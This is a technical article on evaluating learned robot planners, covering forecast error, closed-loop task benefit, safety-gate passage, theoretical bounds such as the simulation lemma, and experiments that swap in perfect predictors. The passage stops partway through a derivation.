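# Evaluating a learned robot planner: prediction quality, closed-loop task benefit and safety-gate passage

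## Learned planners and the three quantities to measure

A robot planner is software that decides what a robot does next, such as where an arm moves its gripper, how a delivery robot steers round a pedestrian, or when an automated car changes lane. A learned planner makes at least part of that decision using what it learned from data instead of rules an engineer wrote. The data may be recordings of people operating a robot, traffic logs or ordinary video. The planner then has to choose actions in situations that never exactly match the data.

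Many learned planners contain a predictor, which forecasts what will happen next, and much research aims to make these forecasts more accurate. Accuracy is only a means to better task performance; the survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) states that "[p]rediction is useful when it improves task success." The robot must also avoid hitting people who share a room or a road with it. Forecast accuracy, task success and safety need separate measurements because a new planner can improve on one and get worse on another.

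### Three designs

One design copies demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. A rule that maps observations to actions is called a policy. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the policy maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these policies usually output a short chunk of actions at a time, which keeps the movement coherent and limits the build-up of small errors. They predict what the demonstrator would have done and need not forecast the world.

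Robots that move among people often use a predictor to forecast where each person will be over the next few seconds, and a separate planner to look for a path that suits the forecast. Engineers can replace either part and keep the other. Some robot arms have a similar division, in which a video model generates the future that the robot should bring about and a second network works out actions that would produce it.

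A third design searches over candidate actions using a world model, which predicts what will follow from the robot's actions. The planner generates many action sequences, runs each through the model and keeps the one predicted to end nearest the goal. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of this type on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 robot platforms. The user specifies the goal with a single image of the finished task.

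### One planning cycle

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a separate predictor. The robot drove between small tables in a room 3.5 metres square while two people carried blocks around it. In each cycle, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and both people, and the predictor used the last 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The planner then sampled 2,000 candidate trajectories and gave each one a penalty that rose with the distance left to the goal, intrusion into people's personal space and any crossing of the room's boundary. It searched for the controls with the lowest total penalty.

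A world-model planner goes through the same steps with a different score. RoboJEPA turns images into lists of numbers called features, and its planner looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁,

where ẑ(a) stands for the features that the model forecasts after the actions a, z_goal for the features of the goal image, and the bars for the sum of absolute differences between the two. The search is approximate: it samples sequences, keeps the best and samples again near those.

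Before the chosen action reaches the motors, it may meet a run-time gate, a check that accepts, alters or rejects each proposal. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use one on a robot arm. A function h measures the margin between the arm and the nearest obstacle, and the arm is safe while h is zero or more. Given a proposed action a, the gate finds the action ã that

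minimises ½‖ã − a‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is a function that is zero at zero and rises with h. In words, the margin may shrink quickly while it is wide, and must stop shrinking by the time it reaches zero. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the arm carries out the nearest action that does.

The robot then executes the plan, usually only the first part, and observes again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a predecessor of RoboJEPA, plans a sequence of actions, executes the first one, observes the new state and plans again. The planner's actions therefore affect what it observes next.

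*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-loop test as one that scores outputs on fixed inputs without executing them, and a closed-loop test as one that runs the policy in an environment that responds and scores the outcome of the task. In an open-loop driving test, a planner sees only the situations that a recorded driver got into, while in a closed-loop test it sees the situations that its own actions lead to (*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Of the 160 benchmarks that Jena and colleagues catalogued, 113 score closed-loop success, 43 score open-loop prediction, and only four turn a forecast into executed action and score the result.

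Researchers test planners in four settings, which differ in whether the planner's actions take effect:

- In replay the planner runs on recorded data and its actions have no effect, so that in the highway work-zone recordings of *WorkIng* (2026), for instance, the log alone fixes how far the vehicle gets.
- In closed-loop simulation the actions take effect, but only in a simulated world.
- In shadow mode the planner runs live beside the system or person in control and a computer merely logs its outputs; *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a set-up in which the old and new versions receive the same inputs and only the old one moves the robot.
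- In a bounded real trial the actions move a real machine within limits set in advance, such as the 15 km/h cap in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) on a car whose planner could request 35.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such tests as stages, from offline data through simulation and shadow mode to a limited release.

### The three quantities

**Prediction quality** is an error on a named set of states. For people's paths the usual measure is average displacement error,

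ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − s*_t‖,

the distance in metres between the forecast position s_t and the true position s*_t, averaged over T time steps. It needs recordings of what later happened, and the natural baseline is another predictor on the same recordings. The set of states has to be named because the error belongs to the states as much as to the predictor. Stratton and colleagues ran their experiment in Michigan and in Toulouse, with different people and a different robot, and a predictor that simply assumes constant walking velocity had an average error of 1.15 metres at the first site and 0.93 at the second. Some errors have no physical unit. Zholus and colleagues average the distance between forecast and actual image features over nine steps in scenes held back from training, which allows comparison only between models that share the same features. For a policy that imitates, the equivalent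 is the distance between its action and the recorded one.

**Closed-loop task benefit** is the new planner's success rate minus a stated baseline's, in percentage points, with both run from matched starts. Each planner must control the robot during its runs, so this benefit cannot be measured in replay or shadow mode. Jena and colleagues do not count a success rate without a baseline, however high, as evidence that prediction helped.

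Both planners should face the same objects, people or traffic in the same initial positions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a study of a safety filter for robot arms, ran episodes in pairs with and without the filter. On one set of simulated tasks, it kept only the 107 of 150 pairs in which the first decision was the same in both runs. Computing conditions also matter, because a gain might come from a faster computer rather than the planner. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends comparing complete operating configurations, including image resolution, the device, its other workload and how many actions the robot carries out before it replans.

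A run can also count as a success even if the robot causes damage on the way. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore reports a success rate, a collision rate and a safe-success rate, which counts only runs that finish the task without a collision. The safe-success rate cannot be calculated from the other two. If a robot succeeds in 80% of runs and collides in 30%, its safe-success rate may be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the runs with collisions also fail.

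**Gate passage** is measured differently for run-time gates and release gates. For a run-time gate, it is the percentage of proposals that the gate accepts unchanged, calculated from a log of proposals and gate decisions. A fair baseline is another planner facing the same gate, at the same settings, in comparable situations. A release gate is a criterion, fixed in advance, that a planner version must meet before it moves to a stage with more exposure. The whole version passes or fails, and the criterion is the baseline.

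*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives an early worked procedure for a release gate. Evaluators sample scenarios, run them and apply scoring rules to the outcomes. Where safety has to be balanced against other aspects of performance, they compare the likelihood and severity of failures with a tolerable level of risk. Regulators now take a similar approach. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, together with a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely.

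The actual rate of harm is the number of collisions or injuries per run, hour or kilometre, and neither form of gate passage measures it. A gate works from an approximation of the world. The gate on Huang and colleagues' arm encloses the robot and the obstacles it has perceived in ellipsoids, so an obstacle that the camera misses imposes no constraint, and a plan that hits it can pass. An over-strict gate stops plans that would have hurt nobody. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports both intervention and collision rates. With one version of the filter, the intervention rate was about 18% and the collision rate 46% on one task. On another task, the intervention rate was lower, at about 13%, but the collision rate was 72%. Judging safety by the intervention rate would therefore have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

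### A delivery robot that waits

Suppose an office delivery robot gets a better predictor of people's paths. The table gives hypothetical figures for 100 deliveries with each version, from the same starting points and with the same time limit.

| Measure | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error on the same recorded walks | 0.60 m | 0.40 m |
| Proposals that the run-time gate accepts unchanged | 90% | 98% |
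| Runs with contact between robot and person | 4 | 1 |
| Deliveries on time | 85 | 70 |

The new forecasts identify more of the moments when someone will cross the robot's path, and the robot stops each time. While stopped, it gives the safety gate little to correct but uses up the time limit. Forecast error has fallen by a third and gate passage has risen by eight points, but the task benefit is minus 15 points. A release gate whose only requirement was at most two contacts in 100 runs would fail the old version and pass the new one. It would also pass a robot that never left its dock, so a test should record engagement, meaning whether the robot attempted the task.

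*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes the "freezing robot problem", a behaviour well known to roboticists in which a robot stops even though it has a way through. The service robot in *TASC* (2026) had the opposite fault. After training that penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision, it seldom ran out of time but collided in 17.4% of runs among ten simulated pedestrians.

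In experiments with real people, too, Stratton and colleagues found that lower forecast error did not bring higher productivity, and Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, found no distinguishable difference in a robot's safety or speed when it used a learned predictor instead of a constant-velocity forecast. By contrast, Zholus and colleagues report a strong correlation between RoboJEPA's forecast error and its success at planning.

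### Rank correlation and confidence intervals

Open-loop tests are cheap, so it is useful to know whether they put planners in the same order as closed-loop tests do. Rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1, for exactly reversed orders, through 0, for no consistent relation, to 1, for identical orders. With n planners and no ties, the common version (Spearman's) is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

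where d is the difference between a planner's places in the two lists. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for eight driving planners and found a correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. That is high, but with eight planners one gets 0.90 even if every planner sits one place away from its position in the other list. Such a test can weed out weak planners. It is a poor way to choose between two close ones, and in this comparison very cautious planners did well in the open-loop ranking and then lost ground in the closed loop through timeouts and slow driving.

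A confidence interval shows how far off a result might be because the number of runs was limited. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the estimated success rate is 90%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The "95%" means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. If the interval for a task benefit includes zero, chance alone could plausibly explain the result. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, one policy's success rate fell from 88% to 83% when the filter was on. The interval for the change was −8 to −2 points, which excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

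The interval's width also depends on what counts as one independent observation. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* reports a safety gain of 30.8 points over the 107 matched pairs of runs, which came from three tasks. The interval is 23.4 to 39.3 points if each pair counts as one observation, and 10.5 to 52.7 points if each task does. A claim about new tasks needs the wider interval, because the pairs sample only three tasks.

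## Theory: why better prediction need not mean better or safer action

A planner uses forecasts to compare plans. A better forecast changes what the robot does only when it changes which plan ranks first, and the newly chosen plan can be worse. Suppose two plans have true scores of 1.0 and 1.2, where lower is better, and two predictors estimate those scores.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Mean squared error | Plan chosen |
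|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1.00 | 1.20 | | A is better |
| Predictor 1 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.25 | A |
| Predictor 2 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.0225 | B |

Predictor 2's mean squared error is about one eleventh of predictor 1's, yet it picks the plan whose cost is 0.2 higher. Predictor 1 overestimates both costs by 0.5, so the difference between them is unchanged. Predictor 2 is off by only 0.15 on each plan, but in opposite directions, which shifts the difference by 0.3 and reverses the 0.2 gap.

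### The simulation lemma

The standard formal link between model error and task performance is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It concerns an agent that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much, with γ below 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. Suppose the model's rewards are never off by more than ε_R, and its probabilities for the next state never differ from the true ones by more than ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all states. The lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, is

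|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value according to the model. An agent that adopts whichever policy looks best in the model loses at most twice this amount compared with the best policy. The factor is two because the model may overrate the policy it favours and also underrate the best one.

The bound is often very loose. Take γ = 0.99, a model with perfect rewards, and ε_T = 0.02, which means that the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The highest possible value is 100, and the lemma allows a value error of 99. Lobel and Parr showed that the usual proof in effect lets the model misplace more than all of the probability over a long run. They derived the smallest bound that holds in every case,

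|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which comes to about 50 here. Doubled, it still allows the agent to lose nearly everything.

The lemma guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the model error does. It does not show which of two imperfect models will lose less, because each bound is only an upper limit. For the two plans above, the doubling rule allows predictor 1 a loss of up to 1.0 and predictor 2 a loss of up to 0.3, but their actual losses are 0 and 0.2. Lobel and Parr's worst case is another example. It has two states, with rewards 1 and 0, and each leads only back to itself. A model that wrongly includes a small chance of moving from the good state to the bad one makes the largest value error the bound permits. But the choice of action makes no difference in this world, so an agent that planned with the wrong model would lose nothing.

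The lemma also requires the error to be small in every state, which no test on recorded data can establish. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a later version for cases where one policy collects the data and another acts. Its bound is the sum of a term that grows with the model's error on the recorded states and a term, with twice the coefficient, that grows with how far the new policy departs from the old one. Better prediction on the recorded data reduces only the first term, so a planner that behaves in new ways can do worse even as its error on that data falls.

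*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a more local bound for a planner that chooses among a limited set of candidates. The loss is at most a constant times twice the model's error near those candidates, plus a term for mistakes in ranking them. This bound requires the model to be accurate only near the candidates, but it still only limits how large the loss can be.

### Objective mismatch

Engineers usually train a world model to give high probability to what happened next in the recordings, but then use it to find actions that earn a high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this discrepancy in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and studied it on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood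 score with the average reward that a planner earned with it over ten trials.

Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to achieve higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole range of states. For some cartpole models, reward also peaked at a very different point in training from the one where error on held-out data was lowest. Stopping at the lowest held-out error, as is usual, would have missed the best planner.

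Lambert and colleagues then took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment. The experiment shows that a model can have a good likelihood score and still earn a low reward. It can't show how often such models arise in practice, because nobody trains a model this way for actual use.

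They proposed giving more weight in training to errors near an expert's path. This improved performance on the cartpole when datasets were small. However, the method needs a good path in advance, and performance declined when the training data lay too close to that path, because the model then handled deviations poorly.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, observes that recent work on generative world models has largely rediscovered this problem without drawing on the earlier answers. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) shows the problem in a newer model, LeWorldModel, which plans from images. It tested three saved versions on a simulated task with two rooms. The version with the lowest one-step forecast error was the worst at reaching distant goals, although the same error ranked the three correctly for near ones.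 Three versions are a small sample, and they also differed in how many past frames the model used. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces the result to the score that the planner minimises. If that score is a poor guide to progress over a long route, better forecasts only help the planner minimise a misleading score more exactly.

### Value equivalence and later answers

If some errors never affect a decision, a model can safely contain them. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planning methods work by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

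(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where π supplies the action a, and s′ is the state that follows. In words, a state is worth the reward available now plus the discounted worth of wherever the agent ends up. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A model for stacking boxes could then be wrong about the colour of the wall at no cost. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxed the condition, so that the model need only give each policy in the set its true value.

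*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the underlying idea in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, but only six affect the task. The others include a colour and the positions of two distracting objects. Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect model, either mainly to the six numbers that matter or only to the six that do not. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner reached the goal in 97% of runs with one and 37% with the other.

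It is hard to know which prediction errors matter. Wang and colleagues could compute this exactly in the grid world, but their attempt to estimate it from a learned model failed. Which errors matter also depends on the task. When they changed the rules so that the colour determined which of two goals was safe, the ranking of models reversed.

This limits how far value equivalence can ensure a robot's safety. A model may be equivalent for value functions that count deliveries but useless for a safety gate that needs the distance to a person's foot. Engineers can add functions that represent safety, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until in the limit only the true model remains.

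*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model for value with the usual losses does not always lead to the correct model and value function, and it proposes corrections. These losses include the one used by MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns a model by predicting rewards, values and its own choice of moves.

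Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that propose solutions to objective mismatch and sorted them into four families. The first uses value equivalence. The second corrects for differences between the training data and the states that matter to the current policy. The third treats model learning and control as a single problem of probabilistic inference. The fourth adjusts the model by passing the task result back through the planner.

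*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward. The objective penalizes the policy for steps that a classifier can tell apart from real ones. When chance affects the outcome, the best model under this objective differs from the true one because it weights the probability of each sequence of events by the reward it brings. The model is therefore optimistic by design. This optimism can speed up learning, and the penalty keeps the bound valid if the classifier is perfect. But a safety gate that used the model's forecasts would rely on optimistic predictions without the penalty.

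### Exploitation of model error by search

Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that an agent may steer towards the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. This can happen without any intention, because a planner that chooses the plan with the best forecast tends to choose plans whose forecasts are too optimistic.

If a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its forecast of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the forecasts are right on average across all the plans. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest forecast, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5σ, so it overstates the chosen plan's value by about that much on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes its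 growth with the number L of nearly tied plans as σ√(2 log L), an approximation for large L that gives about 3.0σ for 100 plans.

In this example the robot loses nothing by its choice, since all the plans are equally good. When the plans differ, it loses if an error makes a mediocre plan look better than a good one. Relying on the inflated forecast is also dangerous. If the forecasts are of clearance from a person, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chosen plan will on average pass 25 cm closer to the person than forecast. Real errors are rarely independent, because similar plans tend to share them, and that weakens the effect.

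Lower average prediction error does not by itself ensure better plans. A new predictor may be more accurate on ordinary plans but badly wrong on a few unusual ones, and a wide search will find those. In Lu and colleagues' simulated tasks, adding candidates soon stopped helping when the choice was based on the model's predictions, but kept helping when it was based on the true outcomes.

### A forecast close to a gate's limit

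A more accurate predictor can also lead a run-time gate to the wrong decision. Suppose a gate requires 0.25 m of clearance and a plan truly has 0.24 m. One predictor forecasts 0.26 m, an error of 2 cm, and the plan passes. Another forecasts 0.14 m, an error of 10 cm, and the gate correctly blocks it. Close to a limit, the direction of the error matters more than its size. But if the second predictor always reads 10 cm low, it will also block a plan with 0.34 m of clearance, so it is not better in general.

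An engineer can allow for this by adding a margin to the gate's threshold. If no forecast is off by more than e, a threshold of 0.25 m + e blocks every plan whose true clearance is below 0.25 m. With e = 0.02 m, the threshold is 0.27 m, which blocks the plan in the example. With e = 0.10 m, the threshold rises to 0.35 m, and the gate may reject plans with as much as 0.45 m of true clearance. A better predictor helps here because the robot stops less often for the same protection. But e has to be the largest error on the plans that the search proposes, which is usually much larger than the average error on recorded data.

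### Compounding error in imitation

A policy that copies demonstrations doesn't compare plans, but it has a different problem. Its training covers only the situations that the demonstrator reached. Once the policy controls the robot, its mistakes help determine which situations it encounters next, and its training may include no examples of them. This change in the mix of situations is called distribution shift.

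Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage it can do. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a state the expert visits. If a run has T steps and each costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

A robot with error rate ε has at most about a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path at some point in T steps. Once it has left, it may incur the full penalty on each of up to T remaining steps, so the total extra penalty may be as high as about T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 out of a possible 100. The extra penalty grows with the square of T in some tasks, so no better bound holds for all tasks.

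The bound falls to uTε if ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u. For u = 2, this gives 0.2 in the same example. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, is meant to lower this error rate. It runs the policy, records what the expert would do in the states that come up, adds those answers to the data and trains the policy again.

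Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that quadratic growth is not inevitable. They trained policies to maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions. With this training, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the run, provided that the total reward stays on a fixed scale and the family of policies includes the expert and is not too complex. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make imitation worse.

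But robots mostly have continuous actions, such as joint speeds. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that a learner cannot reach the accuracy such guarantees assume, because it cannot match a real-valued action exactly. They constructed tasks in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than the error achievable on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens because the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and copying the expert for one destabilises the other. More varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and some policies can too, including those that output chunks of actions.

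*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast a policy's error can grow with and without action chunks. Under the paper's assumptions, the error of a policy that chooses one action at a time can grow as 2^H over H steps. With chunks of k actions, the factor is at most of the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For 20 steps and chunks of 10, that is 121 instead of about a million. A policy that chooses one action at a time from an observation k steps old gets the same improvement, because the older observation has had less time to drift from the demonstrations. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, success was 69% for the one-step policy, 89% with chunks and 94% with delayed observations. On several of these tasks, the one-step and chunked policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations but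 very different success rates.

Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from compounding errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that compounding errors mattered less in their tests than the demonstrator's memory. A person may pause briefly because of something seen earlier, and a policy that sees only the latest image or two cannot tell when the pause should end. The motor controller's gains, which set how strongly the motors correct a deviation, also affect how far imitation errors spread, according to *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026).

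An average over a whole run can hide the few steps that determine whether it succeeds. Suppose one policy is 1 cm off throughout a run of 1,000 steps. Another is 0.5 cm off on 990 steps and 20 cm off on the 10 steps when the gripper makes contact. Their average errors are 1.0 cm and 0.695 cm, so the second policy looks better even though it misses the object. Mean squared error would rank these two correctly, at 1.0 and about 4.2 cm², but it failed on the two plans at the start. Some driving tests give more weight to critical moments for this reason. Lazzati and colleagues recorded a milder case on a drawer-opening task. Their one-step policy predicted about as well as the delayed one except around step 80, where the demonstrator paused before pulling, and it went off course at that point in operation.

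### Misleading cues

A policy can also fit its demonstrations by relying on something that accompanies the right action without causing it, a problem known as causal confusion. For example, suppose a person drives a delivery robot by remote control and the recording includes the robot's speed. If the driver starts or stops once in every 50 steps, a policy that uses the speed to repeat the last action is right 98% of the time. But if that policy controls a stationary robot, the robot will never set off. The driver set off because the corridor had cleared, and the speed only reflected that decision. A policy that based its actions on the corridor and was right 95% of the time would score worse on the recording but might still deliver the parcel.

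Zeng and colleagues say that most imitation policies use only the last image or two to avoid causal confusion. These policies therefore lack the history that a human demonstrator uses. When the researchers gave policies a long enough history, the ones that replanned at every step did best.

World models can take a similar shortcut. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that recent motion in a recording often reveals which action comes next, so a model can forecast the recording well without having learned what the action does. This becomes a problem when a planner uses the model to evaluate actions the demonstrator would not have taken, as planners routinely do.

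### When better prediction helps

Better forecasts improve decisions when they reduce the error in the predicted differences between options. Lu and colleagues give a precise condition. Adding the same amount to every forecast cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which plan has the lowest forecast cost. D is the largest error that remains after the adjustment of this kind that brings the forecasts closest to the true costs. The chosen plan then costs at most 2D more than the best one, and if the best plan beats the runner-up by more than 2D, the planner is certain to choose it. For the two plans at the start, D is 0 for predictor 1 and 0.1 for predictor 2, and the plan chosen with predictor 2 costs 0.2 more than the best one, which is exactly 2D. Min and colleagues similarly separate error shared by all the candidate actions from error specific to each.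 Lu and colleagues' condition concerns the cost that the planner calculates, so it applies to the real task only as far as that cost reflects the task.

Prediction errors also have to shrink in the states the planner will visit, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. A new predictor changes the planner's choices and therefore the states it visits, so evaluators have to measure the error again with the new planner in control.

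Even then, the improvement may be too small to matter, or unnecessary. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so success stayed level while the errors were small and collapsed once they exceeded the cell size. A better forecast doesn't help when errors are already well within the planner's tolerance, but it may help a lot when they are near the limit. Either this or errors in the wrong places could explain why lower forecast error didn't increase productivity in Stratton and colleagues' experiments with people. To tell which, researchers have to change only the predictor.

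## Experiments that change only the predictor

The most direct way to find out what a predictor contributes is to replace it and keep the search, the score and the starting positions the same. In simulation, researchers can replace it with a perfect predictor, called an oracle because it uses true information that no real robot would have. The planner tries each candidate plan in a copy of the simulator, records where the plan leads, and restores the original state before acting. If success rises sharply with the oracle, forecast errors were causing the failures, but if it hardly changes, a better learned predictor is unlikely to help that planner.

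### A perfect predictor in place of a learned one

In *Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026), a planner had to push one of three simulated boxes to within 5 cm of a goal. It never succeeded with either of two learned predictors, although random actions worked 15% of the time. Prediction was clearly at fault, because the planner succeeded in every episode when it used the true simulator as its predictor.

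One of the two learned models had about 40% of the other's error, almost entirely because it correctly predicted that stationary boxes would stay still. For boxes that moved, it was little more accurate than a forecast of no motion. After Thakkar and colleagues changed its inputs and retrained it on more varied data, its success rate rose to 23%, which was not significantly better than random, while the less accurate model still never succeeded.

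Correcting only part of the predictor can also help. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a system that handles moving objects and has to estimate their velocity. Supplying the true velocity raised success from 83.3% to 92.3%, and also replacing the system's synthesised images with true ones raised it to 94.0%. The controller stayed the same throughout.

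In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result with LeWorldModel, the image-based model from the previous section. They ran 600 episodes on each of two simulated tasks and replaced the learned predictor with the true dynamics, without changing how candidates were scored or how many there were. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a block-moving task but fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%, on a task where the goal is in another room.

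Most of the failures that remained with a perfect predictor happened because the search never sampled a plan that would work. In 86 of the 87 failed two-room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed block episodes, neither of the two recorded planning rounds contained a candidate that would have reached the goal. Gao and colleagues then went back to the learned predictor, started the search near an action sequence from a similar demonstration, and added a learned score for promising actions. Success rose to 99.2% on the two-room task and 94.7% on the block task, well above what the perfect predictor had achieved.

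The score also matters, because the search samples new candidates near those that score best. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports the same substitution with two scores. One is the straight-line distance between the forecast and goal features, and the other is the distance along the latent manifold, which is roughly the set of features that real scenes produce. On a two-room task, the oracle lowered success by 5 to 8 points with the straight-line score but solved every test case with the manifold score. With the manifold score, it raised success by 7 to 24 points on a block-moving task and a block-pushing task.

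A possible explanation is that two positions on either side of a wall can have similar features even though the route between them is long. A planner that minimises the straight-line distance more exactly may press against the wall instead of heading for the door. This might also be why Gao and colleagues' search, which used a straight-line score, found no working candidates in so many episodes.

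### Targets beyond the end of the forecast

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested whether a larger predictor lets a planner aim at more distant targets. The experiments used simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening doors and drawers, that take an expert 16 to 53 control steps. The planner forecast the outcome of each candidate plan five steps ahead and scored the plan by how close the forecast came to the target.

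The planner's range is the distance to the furthest target at which, on average, no more than 10% of random action sequences scored better than the expert's. To measure it, the experiment took points from expert demonstrations and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random action sequences. The targets were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead.

With the image encoder that performed most consistently, the range was 10 steps. Increasing the predictor's size from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters made its feature forecasts more accurate but left the range at 10 steps. The test would have missed an improvement to 15 steps, because the next distance tested after 10 was 20. It also covered only four door and drawer tasks, and it measured how well the planner ranked actions, not how many tasks it completed.

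A longer forecast extended the range. For targets 20 steps ahead, about a third of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the forecast covered five steps. When it covered all 20, the expert's sequence scored better than every random one in every case.

Alrasheed and colleagues then removed prediction error by having the planner look five steps ahead in the real simulator. It scored each candidate by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. Over 320 episodes, success fell from 92% with targets five steps ahead to 41% with targets 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, success was 40% for the 20-step targets.

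The forecasts had no errors, so forecast error cannot explain this drop. When the target is far beyond the forecast, good and bad candidate plans can end at similar distances from it. A good plan may also move away from the target at first, for example to get the gripper into position before a grasp.

The planner still needed a trained predictor. In an earlier comparison with subgoals five steps ahead, planners with trained predictors succeeded in 75.8% of episodes, while one with an untrained predictor and the same subgoals succeeded in 0.8%. Better prediction may also help more once the forecast reaches the target. On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 5 to 20 steps and cut the number of candidates to keep the computation equal. Success rose from 17% to 29% with the learned predictor and from 4% to 46% with the simulator. However,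 the two used different scores, so the difference between these gains is not due to prediction error alone.

### Repairing part of the error

An oracle can also correct one part of a forecast and leave the rest wrong. Min and colleagues did this to find out which errors affect a planner's choices. They restored a simulator to the same state, ran K different action sequences from it, and compared each forecast p_j with the outcome z_j, both expressed as features. Let e_j = p_j − z_j be the error for candidate j, and ē the average of these errors over all K candidates. Each error equals ē + (e_j − ē), so squaring and averaging gives

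(1/K) Σ‖e_j‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ‖e_j − ē‖².

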